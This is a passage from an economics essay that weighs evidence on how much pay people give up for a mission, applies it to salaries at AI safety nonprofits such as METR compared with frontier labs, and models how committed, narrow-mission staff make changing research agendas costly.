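Experiments randomly assign who hears about the mission, so differences in workers' ability are less likely to distort the comparison. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for a few cents. She told 342 workers that the company gave money to charities such as the Red Cross, and told another 92 nothing about charity. All the workers marked which payments, from nothing up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task interpreting an image. A random draw set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the task. Workers could lose the job by overstating the minimum they would accept but could not raise their pay, so their answers should be close to their true reservation wages.

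Workers who read about the charities would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who did not. Burbano puts the discount at about 12%, just short of conventional statistical significance. It came mostly from workers with perfect ratings from past employers, who wanted about 7 cents more than other workers if they had not read about the charities but almost the same amount if they had.

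Burbano then worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for longer freelance jobs. Applicants who learned nothing about the company's aims bid $131 on average. Those who read that it wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73, or 44% less.

That number is probably far too high. Only 79 people applied, and a few very high bids account for much of the difference. After adjusting for some characteristics of the applicants and dropping the most extreme bids, Burbano gets a difference of $33 or $28 instead of $58, depending on which bids she drops. The two groups also differed by chance, with 46% of the applicants who saw no message living in the United States, compared with 26% of those who saw one. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may have impressed people who didn't care about the environment.

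It's not clear that either message worked by appealing to a mission. On Mechanical Turk, workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treated its workers well would accept almost 4 cents less than those who didn't. Once Burbano accounted for this, whether the programme made workers feel good had little effect on the pay they would accept. Even a completely selfish worker would prefer an honest employer, so some of the 12% may be what people will give up to avoid being cheated. A researcher choosing between METR and OpenAI doesn't have that reason to accept less, because she already knows that both will pay her.

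An experiment by Frank and Smith (2014), which Burbano cites, comes closer to testing a difference in mission. Both employers were non-governmental organisations, and Mechanical Turk workers would accept lower wages from the one that did more socially useful work. But these jobs were also tiny, and a worker's willingness to give up 2 cents for a good cause doesn't show that she would give up half her salary for it.

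### More applicants at the same wage

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, founded a company that did data entry for real clients, and advertised for staff on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They sent a letter describing the job to 1,103 people who replied, offering either $11 or $15 an hour at random. About half the letters contained four extra sentences, which explained that some clients were charities, such as ones helping poor children get an education, and that the company charged these charities only what the work cost.

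| Hourly wage | Applied after the ordinary letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30% | 38% |
| $15 | 41% | 49% |

Overall, the extra sentences raised applications by about 24%, and the $4 pay rise raised them by about 32%. The company got almost as many applicants by offering $11 and mentioning the charities as by offering $15 and leaving them out.

The experiment doesn't directly measure how much pay people would give up, because applicants had not committed to taking the job and Hedblom and colleagues did not ask for the lowest wage they would take. If applications rise steadily with pay, the four sentences increased them by as much as a $3 raise would have. The company could then offer $11 where it would otherwise have needed to offer $14, a saving of about 21%. However, the original advert had given a range of $11 to $15, so people offered $11 knew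 that they were getting the minimum. Some may have been too annoyed to apply, which would change the estimated effect of each extra dollar on applications.

The extra applicants matter to METR, which says it is short of people, not money. But they would help only if they could do the work, and a mission that attracts more candidates may attract better or worse ones.

### Harder work for the same pay

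Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants to record details of street photographs for ten days. On alternate days, the workers saw an on-screen notice that the day's work was for a charity. On those days they took 24% less time per photograph and spent 42% less paid time idle between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. They did not choose to work longer hours.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer can benefit from its staff's motivation through lower pay or more effort. A study that measures only pay would miss the extra effort. METR, for example, may benefit from its staff's commitment partly through longer working hours, which don't appear in its salary range.

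Lea Cassar's *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (2019) looks at how employers choose between mission and pay as incentives. In laboratory experiments, some participants played employers, who set the pay per unit of effort, and others played workers, whose effort could also produce a donation to charity. Workers tried harder when it did. Employers who didn't care about the charity used this to offer lower rates, while those who cared a lot offered higher rates to increase the donation. The paper's model implies both responses, since the bonus, (π − θ)/2, falls as the worker cares more (θ) and rises as the employer cares more (π).

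An employer committed to its mission may not cut pay by as much as its workers would accept. If METR's leaders care as much as its staff about getting its tests done, they have a reason to pay for more effort even when they could hire the same people for less.

Cassar also found that workers tried no harder for a charity they had chosen than for one another participant had picked, which fits poorly with the idea that a mission has to match the worker's own preferences. *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) found the opposite among employees of a humanitarian nonprofit. Perhaps most of Cassar's participants thought one good cause was about as good as another, whereas people who have made a career of a particular cause do not.

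*Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause*, a field experiment with 246 short-term workers, provides some support for this. Workers who had chosen to work for a social cause performed about half a standard deviation better than those randomly assigned to the same job. If performance is normally distributed, that would move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. Among those randomly assigned, the cause improved performance only for people who already had a prosocial attitude. The people who chose the cause may also have been better workers already, so the mission may not explain the whole difference. Still, METR's staff chose METR, and experiments that assign a cause at random could easily understate how much a mission means to people like them.

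### What nonprofit workers earn

Wage records have the advantage of covering real careers. *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (Leete, 2001) compares the wages of 4.1 million private-sector employees using the 1990 US census. Across the whole economy, nonprofit workers earned the same as for-profit workers with similar characteristics, or slightly more, but there were significant differences in both directions within particular occupations and industries.

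The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024) finds that nonprofit workers earn 4 to 7% less than workers with similar characteristics at for-profit companies. It uses data on between 130,000 and 184,000 workers a year up to 2022. Before adjusting for those characteristics, hourly pay is 5 to 13% higher at nonprofits, but nonprofit workers are also older, better educated and more likely to be professionals, and almost a quarter of them work in hospitals.

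The reversal is a good reason to distrust any raw pay gap, including the one between METR and the labs. Hours can mislead as badly as education. If a lab researcher works 70 hours a week for $1 million a year and a METR researcher works 40 hours for $503,116, the lab pays about $275 an hour and METR about $242. A 50% gap in annual pay shrinks to 12% by the hour, and the METR researcher might be there for her weekends. (These hours are invented, and METR's staff may work just as long.)

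Adjusting for education and occupation doesn't remove unrecorded differences in ability. Some studies deal with these by following the same people as they move between nonprofit and for-profit jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that such studies generally find very small pay gaps. A discount of 4 to 7% is therefore at the high end of what the American evidence on nonprofits in general supports.

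Workers may value the mission more than a small wage gap suggests. Nonprofit managers can't keep the profits, so they have less reason to hold costs down and may pay generously. If workers would accept 10% less for the mission and managers gave back 6%, the measured gap would be 4%. Managers may also hire better staff because they care more about quality, which could explain why nonprofits in health care often pay more than their for-profit rivals.

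Nonprofit status is also a poor measure of whether an organisation has a mission. American law counts cemetery companies and mutual insurers as nonprofits, and presumably few of their employees accept lower pay for the sake of a mission. A study of workers in Florida found a small nonprofit pay gap overall, but a larger one at churches and civic organisations than at commercial nonprofits such as banks. METR is much more like a civic organisation than a bank, so the average gap for all nonprofits probably understates how much pay its staff give up.

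### The sustainability wage gap in Sweden

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, have better data than the American studies. They use records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017, and focus on men because the army's enlistment tests had measured their reasoning and personality. They also asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries are on a five-point scale.

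Men in the fifth of industries that people rated highest earned about 8% less than similar men doing the same occupation in other industries in the same year. In occupations that exist in nearly every industry, the gap was about 13%. When Krueger and colleagues rated industries by greenhouse gas emissions instead of people's opinions, the gap was 6 to 7%.

Low ability is an unlikely reason for the lower pay in sustainable industries, because men in those industries scored higher on the enlistment tests. They also did not work shorter hours. Their wages did not grow fast enough to make up for the lower starting pay, and a gap remained after more than ten years in the job.

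Following men who moved between sustainable and other industries gives a pay gap of about 5%, rather than 8%. The gap seems to be smaller because men who move differ from those who stay, not because hidden differences in ability inflated the 8%. When Krueger and colleagues compared different men in the ordinary way, but included only those who had moved at some point, they also got about 5%. Among men who had only ever worked in one type of industry, the gap was about 10%, which makes sense if those who care most about the environment never leave for a polluter.

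One remaining doubt is that some industries pay everyone well for reasons unrelated to the environment. An oil company, for example, might share its profits with its accountants. Comparing companies within the same industry removes most of this problem, and in that comparison the highest-rated companies paid about 4% less than their peers. Companies also paid more in years when they had been in the news for bad behaviour, as one would expect if they had to pay people to overlook their reputations. The 4% figure is probably the safest of the Swedish estimates, though according to the study, no single test settles the matter.

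The sustainability gap also measures something weaker than a mission. An accountant at a railway may like that trains are clean, but she would do much the same work at a mining company, and her own effort hardly affects the climate. Krueger and colleagues compare the gap with the one for Swedish teachers and social workers, whose jobs people often do for their own sake. The sustainability gap is a quarter to two-fifths as large, which implies that teachers and social workers earn roughly 20 to 25% less than comparable workers. That figure may be closer to what a mission is worth to people who do the work themselves, but teaching also differs from other jobs in many other ways, such as its holidays.

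### The estimates together

Krueger and colleagues cite more recent work by Schneider, Brun and Weber (2025) and by Colonnelli and colleagues (2026) as further evidence that people will give up pay to work for sustainable or socially responsible employers. They say such evidence now comes from the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. There seems to be no meta-analysis of the pay discount, and an average of the figures below would mean very little because they measure different things.

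| Evidence | What it measures | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry jobs that allow publishing (Sanders and Schneier) | Lower pay accepted | roughly 20% | Publishing is not a mission |
| One-minute online tasks (Burbano) | Lower pay accepted | 12% | Tiny sums; may reflect trust in the employer |
| Freelance data entry (Burbano) | Lower pay requested | 44% | 79 applicants and some extreme bids |
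| Letters about data-entry jobs (Hedblom and colleagues) | More applicants | 24% | An application is not an acceptance |
| Data entry for charities (Hedblom and colleagues) | Less time per item | 24% | Ten days of simple work |
| Choosing a social cause (*Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision*) | Better performance | half a standard deviation | The choosers may be better workers |
| US nonprofits, 1990 (Leete) | Lower pay received | zero, or slightly higher pay | Many nonprofits have little mission |
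| US nonprofits, 1994–2022 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Lower pay received | 4 to 7% | Smaller when the same people change jobs |
| Sustainable industries in Sweden (Krueger and colleagues) | Lower pay received | 8% | Industries differ in other ways |
| Sustainable companies within an industry (Krueger and colleagues) | Lower pay received | 4% | Sustainability is a weak sort of mission |

Most estimates of how much pay people give up for something like a mission fall between zero and about 13%. The Elance bids are the exception and deserve little weight.

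### From a few per cent to half a million dollars

An engineer who could earn $503,116 at METR or about $1 million at OpenAI faces a gap of about $497,000. If the mission were worth 8% of her OpenAI pay, it would account for $80,000 of that gap, or $130,000 at 13%. Taken at face value, the best wage studies leave about three-quarters or more of the gap unexplained.

But these averages probably shouldn't be applied directly to METR, because it needs so few people. A fifth of Swedish industries can't be staffed by environmentalists alone, so the wage gap there depends on workers who care only a little about the environment. METR has 35 staff, while Anthropic has roughly 5,300. If one lab researcher in a hundred would give up half her pay for METR's mission, there would be more than enough of them to fill METR's posts, but the average discount wouldn't show that they existed. The averages are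 therefore less useful here than Sauermann and Roach's finding that some scientists would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, while others readily would.

Income also makes a large difference, but its effect is hard to predict. Someone who earns $50,000 might take a 10% pay cut, or $5,000, for a mission, but it is hard to infer from that how much she would give up if she earned $1 million.

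- If the mission is worth a fixed sum to her, she would still give up $5,000.
- If an extra 1% of pay matters equally to her at every income, she would still give up 10%, which is now $100,000.
- If an extra 1% matters half as much to her each time her income doubles, she would give up about $690,000.

In the last case, her satisfaction from pay of c dollars is proportional to −1/c, so the lowest pay x she would accept satisfies 1/x − 1/1,000,000 = 1/45,000 − 1/50,000, which makes x about $310,000. The fixed sum seems too low, since rich people generally give more to charity than poor people do, but either of the other answers could be right. So if ordinary workers accept a 10% discount, the discount AI researchers accept could be much smaller than the METR gap or larger than it. We can't use the studies to narrow that range, because none of them tested people earning anything like a lab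 salary.

The studies compare wages, which people can spend straight away, but a cautious person might not count a lab's equity in full. This difference also suggests a smaller discount.

Someone who really turned down $1 million a year to work at METR, and expected to receive it, must value METR's advantages at $497,000 a year or more. The mission may not account for all of that. If the 20% discount for publishing applied to her, publishing would account for $200,000, and shorter hours or better colleagues might account for some of the rest.

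There seems to be no published survey of what pay AI safety researchers would accept. Stern's method would suit them because the field is small and some of them must have had offers from a nonprofit and a lab in the same month. In a survey, these researchers could report both offers, including what they expected the shares to be worth when they decided, and whether each employer would have let them publish. They could also report how far their current pay would have to fall before they left, and whether their answer would change if their employer moved them to a different research agenda.

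## Whether low pay selects committed researchers or weaker ones

An employer that could afford higher salaries may keep them low to put off applicants who don't care about the mission, since it can't observe motivation directly. Frederico Finan, an economist at Berkeley, gave Government Executive (2013) an extreme example. He said an employer who offers a penny can be sure that whoever takes the job loves it, while one who offers $100,000 will get many more applicants, some of whom only want the money.

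Low pay is an unreliable filter for commitment, because people with no better offer will accept it too. It also drives away people who care a great deal about the work but have children or debts. An employer that pays little may get the most committed researchers, or only those who had no other offers.

### Two traits and one salary

Some early economic models of low pay as a filter left out ability. Barigozzi and Burani (2015), in *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, credit Heyes and, separately, Delfgaauw and Dur with showing that workers who care more about a job will accept lower wages for it. Raising pay therefore brings in people who care less on average. Handy and Katz had already considered ability in their 1998 work on nonprofit managers, finding that low wages attract managers who are more devoted but less able, because able managers can earn more elsewhere.

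An example shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose able researchers can earn $1 million at a lab and less able ones can earn $400,000 at an ordinary software company. Half of each group are committed to reducing the risk from AI and would give up half their pay to work on it. The rest would give up nothing. The four kinds of researcher are equally common, and a nonprofit has to offer everyone the same salary.

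| Salary | Who would accept | Share committed | Share able |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | The less able who are committed | 100% | 0% |
| $400,000 | All the less able | 50% | 0% |
| $500,000 | All the less able, and the able who are committed | 67% | 33% |
| $1,000,000 | Everyone | 50% | 50% |

Raising the salary from $200,000 to $400,000 wastes money because it only adds less able applicants who don't care about the mission. Raising it from $400,000 to $500,000 makes the applicants both more able and more committed. Above $500,000, further raises make the nonprofit's applicants more able but less committed.

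The results change if the nonprofit can test ability and reject less able applicants. At $500,000, everyone who passes the test is committed, because an able person who didn't care about the mission would be at a lab. At $1 million, only half of those who pass are committed. At $400,000, nobody passes, because no able person applies. So low pay can select very well for commitment if the employer can judge ability some other way and pays enough for able people to apply.

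A pay rise can also make applicants both less committed and less able on average. If labs paid able researchers only $600,000, the committed ones would work at the nonprofit for $300,000. At that salary, all the applicants would be committed and half would be able. Raising it to $400,000 would add only less able people who don't care, so the committed share would fall to 67% and the able share to 33%. Barigozzi and co-authors found the same possibility in a formal model with a single flat wage. In this example, it occurs when able people's pay elsewhere is less than twice that of less able people. Frontier labs pay so much for ability that safety nonprofits should probably worry more about offering too little to attract any able researchers.

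An employer can avoid much of this by offering different pay for different work. In Barigozzi and Burani's main model, a mission-driven firm and an ordinary one compete for workers whose ability and motivation they can't observe, and each firm pays more for more demanding tasks. Unless one firm is efficient enough to hire everyone, motivated workers go to the mission-driven firm and the rest go to the ordinary one, whatever their ability. The mission-driven firm's staff are then no less able on average than the other firm's, as long as ability and motivation are unrelated in the population. METR's wide salary range may help it in this way, although the top of the range still has to be high enough for its most able recruits.

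The example also assumes that everyone committed would give up the same share of their pay. An able researcher who cares just as much but has two children and a Bay Area mortgage might need $700,000, so she wouldn't apply to a nonprofit paying $500,000. People who are already rich can accept low pay without caring much about the mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*, cites an estimate that Anthropic's sale of shares left 598 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each. If one of them took a job at METR, the salary she accepted would be very weak evidence of her commitment.

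### Higher pay in Mexico

Three field experiments have tested how better terms change the kind of people an organisation attracts. For the first, *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with the Mexican government as it hired 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. The government advertised the job in 106 towns, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 towns chosen at random and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. In all, 2,254 people sat a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

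The higher salary attracted more capable applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those who applied at the lower salary, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. The number of applicants per town who had earned more than 5,500 pesos roughly doubled.

The higher salary also attracted slightly more motivated applicants. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the index of public service motivation, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Raising the salary also increased the acceptance rate for job offers from 43% to 58%.

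Dal Bó and colleagues explain this with a model in which the effect of higher pay depends on how ability and public spirit are related. If they are unrelated, higher pay lowers average motivation. Higher pay raises both average ability and average motivation if abler people tend to be more public-spirited and the link is strong enough. Their data fit the second case, but they measured motivation with a questionnaire and did not follow recruits into the job to see who worked harder.

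### Higher advertised earnings in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found nearly the opposite. She worked with BRAC, a large development charity, as it recruited women in rural Uganda to be part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers, and they earn money by selling products such as soap and pain relievers.

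J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes how BRAC showed 4,863 women one of three leaflets about the job. One leaflet stated that a promoter would earn at least 7,000 shillings (about $2) a month, another up to 30,000 shillings (about $9), and the third up to 200,000 shillings (about $59). All three figures were within the range that existing promoters earned.

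The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw it. The recruits it attracted carried out fewer checks on mothers. After two years, their quit rate was 14 percentage points higher than the 19% among recruits who saw the lowest figure, or about 33%.

Deserranno argues that the women used the pay to guess what the job was like. In a separate experiment, she showed the leaflets to other women without inviting them to apply. Those who saw the highest figure were 17% more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of improving health. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress volunteering and play down the earnings.

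### Career prospects in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the career prospects advertised for a job instead of its pay. Zambia's government was creating a new civil service job for rural health workers, and officials worried that ambitious applicants would care less about their villages. Recruitment posters in half of 48 districts promised a chance to "gain skills and boost your career", while those in the other half asked whether people wanted to serve their community.

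The career posters attracted people with better exam results and more ambition. On average, these applicants also seemed to care somewhat less about their communities, scoring 2.34 on a measure of social motivation compared with 2.51 for the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The best-qualified applicants in the two groups cared about their communities to a similar degree. Ashraf and colleagues had predicted this because talented people have other options, so they must care about the work to want it. Every able applicant is committed at $500,000 in the earlier example for the same reason.

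Local panels then picked two people for each health post, giving a lot of weight to exam results. The people they chose had the same social motivation score in both groups, 2.55, but those who had seen the career posters had better exam results. If the panels had picked at random, the social motivation score would typically have been 2.46 in the career group and 2.54 in the other group.

All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference probably came from who had applied. Over their first 18 months, the workers from the career districts made 29% more household visits, without working longer hours. They were no more likely to quit. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

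### Why the results differ

The offers were very different. The Mexican government raised pay by a third for a job that was plainly public service at either salary. In Uganda, the highest pay figure was more than 28 times the lowest, and the job combined health care with selling. A woman who had never heard of the job could reasonably take $59 a month as a sign that it was mostly selling.

The number of applicants also matters. Zambian panels had more than seven applications for each position and good information about ability, so they could pass over weak candidates. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy. The Ugandan job also took about 15 hours a week, usually on top of other work. Because an able woman could take it without giving up her main income, low pay was less likely to keep able people away than it would be for a full-time job.

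Weak motivation may not fully explain the high quit rate in Uganda. Ashraf and colleagues describe the 14-point gap as the difference between women who had a bad surprise about their earnings and women who didn't. Someone who joined expecting up to $59 a month and earned $10 might well leave, even if she cared about her neighbours' health.

METR is in some ways more like the Zambian government than like BRAC. It can test applicants' technical ability, and most applicants presumably know what it does, so a higher salary wouldn't make them think it was a commercial business. But METR says it is short of suitable people, so it can't be as choosy as the Zambian panels. Also, 70% of the Zambian applicants were farmers, and none of the experiments tested what happens when the people an employer wants can earn $1 million elsewhere.

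### The salary debate among effective altruists

Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They have argued about salaries for years, especially since large donors made it possible for nonprofits to pay more. They mostly disagree about whether a well-funded nonprofit should pay moderately or close to the market rate, and hardly anyone wants salaries that people can't live on.

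The best argument for moderate pay is that it may select people who care about the mission, which matters when a manager can't check their decisions. Researchers often choose which question to work on, and those who care less about the mission may choose the most interesting one over the most useful one. Staff also tend to hire people like themselves, so a few poorly chosen recruits could gradually change a small organisation. A high salary may even put off some very committed people, who expect it to attract somebody just as good and would rather work where they are harder to replace.

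However, willingness to take a pay cut and good judgement about how to reduce risk are separate traits. Many people accept low pay for work they enjoy or for causes that do little good, while a careful researcher who would always pick the most useful question may need higher pay to support a family. If her work is worth several times her salary, losing her to save $200,000 a year is a bad bargain. A committed person who doesn't need the extra money can donate it.

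*Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer who donates to AI safety groups, argues for paying near the market rate. It was written in response to the salaries announced by Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs an online forum where many safety researchers write. The engineer points out that low pay is only part of the sacrifice, because most jobs at such nonprofits do less for a programmer's career than jobs at big technology companies. The loss of future earnings could be much larger than the immediate pay cut. A nonprofit that matched Google's salaries would also get noticed by programmers who had never heard of its mission, and some of them would agree with it once they had. The engineer concedes that some candidates would pretend to share the mission, but considers this manageable.

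Cost is a more serious objection to market pay than the essay allows. Suppose a nonprofit pays ten researchers $500,000 each and finds an eleventh who wants $1 million. If it pays everyone equally, hiring her costs $6 million a year, because the other ten each get a $500,000 raise. Paying only her $1 million would be far cheaper, but the nonprofit would then pay its least committed researcher twice as much as the others, who might resent it.

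The experiments and the example suggest that an organisation that can judge ability should pay enough for able, committed people to take the job, including those with children. For most safety nonprofits, that probably means paying more than they do now but less than labs do. Matching lab pay makes sense only if they have run out of able, committed people and the work is valuable enough to justify hiring able people who don't care about the mission.

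### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic can't use low pay as a filter. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the company's November 2026 share sale. In *Scoop*, an August article for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Mills attributes this to a single unnamed source, but it would be surprising if Amodei hadn't wondered about it.

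Anthropic instead relies partly on a culture interview, which an employee chosen for the task conducts with every candidate. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. Two former employees said that the question about money was added later, though posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

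Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its offers. This may put off a few people who would push hard for more money. It also means that candidates don't lose money by seeming devoted, and they all have a reason to exaggerate their commitment. If an employer paid committed people less, as in Besley and Ghatak's model, candidates would have a reason to hide their commitment.

### Whether candidates can learn the right answers

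Selfish candidates can surely fake commitment in an interview. Anthropic's careers page states that everyone is there for the mission, and anyone can now read about the stock question in the news. A selfish candidate loses nothing by giving the answer the interviewer wants, but she would forgo $1 million by turning down a salary of that size.

Some candidates already pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that provides them, told Bloomberg that this makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. With a raise that large, $5,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it improves the candidate's chance of getting the job by 2.5 percentage points. Much of this coaching is presumably for technical interviews, but a coach can easily prepare someone for questions about values too.

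Coaching could make the culture interview much less useful. Suppose half of the candidates are committed, and 90% of them pass the interview, along with 20% of the others. Then 82% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 60%, the committed share of those who pass falls to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected with no interview.

The interview may also reject people for being honest. One person wrote on Blind that their interviewer didn't seem to like it when they admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero. But someone can be sorry to lose a fortune and still think that stopping was right. It would be better to ask what the candidate would do next.

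The Mexican experiment had a milder version of this problem. Nobody told the applicants whether the motivation questionnaire would affect their chances, and they signed a statement that their answers were accurate. Dal Bó and colleagues found no pattern in the data that suggested much faking. Still, 76% of the applicants said they had voted in the last election, while turnout in the 2006 presidential election was just under 59%. The applicants may have been unusually civic-minded, or some may have said they voted when they hadn't. Anthropic's candidates know that their answers count, so they have more reason to exaggerate.

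Past actions are harder to fake. Deserranno could distinguish women by whether they had volunteered in health care before BRAC arrived. For a safety researcher, the equivalent might be unpaid work on the subject, or a well-paid job she turned down before she heard about the interview. The question about a past moral quandary partly tests for this, though few interviewers will check the story. But judging people by their past actions favours those who could afford to work unpaid or turn jobs down, a fault it shares with low pay.

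### Testing for an agenda or for the goal

An employer that finds a reliable test of commitment still has to decide what people should be committed to. For example, a nonprofit that studies the internal workings of models could ask candidates why its research agenda is the best way to make AI safe, and hire those who answer with the most conviction. Or it could ask what evidence would persuade them to stop working on that agenda. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the risk from AI may have doubts about every agenda, and so do badly on the first question but well on the second.

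A nonprofit has good reasons to hire people who believe in its research agenda. They may know more about it and may persist through long stretches when nothing works. But if the nonprofit later decides that testing models for dangerous abilities would do more good, its staff will be people it hired for believing otherwise.

A company can select people in this way without meaning to. In a November 2026 post that Fore quotes, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. This may well improve the industry, but staff who joined because of a particular practice may object if Anthropic replaces it with something that serves the same goal better.

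Low pay can have the same effect, even when the employer never asks about the agenda. Suppose two able researchers have lab offers of $1 million, and each would give up $300,000 to reduce the risk from AI. One of them also loves studying the internal workings of models and would give up another $200,000 to do it. If the nonprofit pays $500,000, it can hire only her. If it later moves her to testing, she will want $700,000 to stay. If it had paid $700,000, it could have hired both, and either would have been willing to switch at the same salary.

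## Why changing direction costs more when the mission is narrow

A company that cares only about profit changes direction whenever the new work would earn it more. If fraud detection starts to pay better than photo editing, a software firm can move its engineers across, and most will go along as long as their pay and hours stay the same. An employer that relies on its staff's commitment also has to consider how they feel about the new work, because that commitment has been saving it money. Besley and Ghatak use this difference to explain why people complain that public bureaucracies resist innovation. They think the same argument applies to religious organisations and advocacy groups, which critics often accuse of rigidity.

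### When an employer refuses a better project

In the model, a project's success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker. If the worker has poor alternatives, the employer's best bonus leaves the employer with (π + θ)/2 from each success. The chance of success is also (π + θ)/2, so the employer's expected gain, ignoring the fixed wage, is (π + θ)²/4. A change of direction benefits the employer only if π + θ rises, so switching to a project with a higher π doesn't help if θ falls by more than π rises.

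Suppose a nonprofit's leaders value success at testing models for dangerous abilities at 0.7 and success at interpretability at 0.6. Their researcher values success at testing at 0.1 and success at interpretability at 0.3.

| | Interpretability | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success to the leaders (π) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Value of success to the researcher (θ) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Effort, which is also the chance of success | 0.45 | 0.40 |
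| Bonus | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expected value of the work to the leaders | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Expected pay | 0.0675 | 0.12 |
| Employer's expected gain | 0.2025 | 0.16 |

The leaders estimate that testing would do slightly more good than interpretability, even though the researcher would put less effort into it. But her expected pay would rise by almost 80%, which costs more than the extra good is worth, so the nonprofit turns down testing. It would switch if she valued success at testing at more than 0.2.

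The condition is the same for a researcher with a lab offer. If her outside option is 0.18, as in the earlier example, her effort is 0.6 on either project, and the employer gains 0.6 × (π + θ − 0.6). Switching to testing would reduce that gain from 0.18 to 0.12.

Refusing makes sense only if the nonprofit has a good use for the money it saves. The model treats a unit of money as worth the same as a unit of good done. But a nonprofit that is short of people rather than money, like METR, might pay the researcher more and switch, since switching does slightly more good (0.28 rather than 0.27).

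A donor who preferred testing could also offer the nonprofit slightly more than the 0.0425 it would lose by switching, on the condition that it switches. Besley and Ghatak warn that such conditions make organisations less productive, because the staff, and possibly the leaders, care less about a mission that someone else has imposed. They expect morale to fall for the same reason when a new government changes a public agency's mission.

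### Putting a price on narrowness

In one version of the model, Besley and Ghatak place missions on a line from 0 to 1. Their example is a school curriculum, where 0 is a secular education and 1 is a highly religious one. A teacher's θ is highest when the school teaches her ideal curriculum, and it falls with the square of the distance from that ideal. All teachers in the example are equally sensitive to distance, so nobody has a narrower mission than anyone else. One extra number, which isn't in their paper, lets narrowness vary:

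θ = A − (k/2)d²

Here A is the value a researcher places on success at her preferred research agenda, d is how far her employer moves her from it, and k is the narrowness of her mission. Besley and Ghatak's own formula has k = 1. Someone with k = 0 has a completely broad mission and values success equally on any agenda.

Four hypothetical researchers differ only in k. Each has A = 0.2 and an outside option of 0.18, so at first each supplies effort of 0.6 and earns 0.24, compared with 0.36 for someone who doesn't care about the mission. Their employer then moves them halfway along the line (d = 0.5).

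| Narrowness (k) | θ after the move | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.315 | 0.075 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The employer loses a quarter of its discount at k = 0.4 and all of it at k = 1.6. If 0.36 stands for $1 million at a lab, all four researchers were earning about $667,000. To move, the researcher with k = 0.4 would want $750,000 and the one with k = 1.6 would want the full $1 million.

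The formula squares the distance, so small moves cost very little. Moving the researcher with the narrowest mission a quarter of the way along the line would cost 0.03, compared with 0.12 for moving them halfway. An employer could apparently save a lot by choosing a new agenda fairly close to the old one.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for research on topics it had chosen. Getting them to work on even marginally different topics took a substantial amount of money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered much more than the amount of funding. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

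That comparison may exaggerate the cost of a small move, because most biomedical topics are unrelated to any one scientist's work, and a topic at the 80th percentile could still be very unfamiliar. The scientists could also ignore the offer and apply for other grants, which a nonprofit's employees can't do as easily. Still, if the first small step away from an agenda is expensive, a compromise may cost an employer nearly as much as a complete change. Myers also finds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

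### The most that a lost mission can cost

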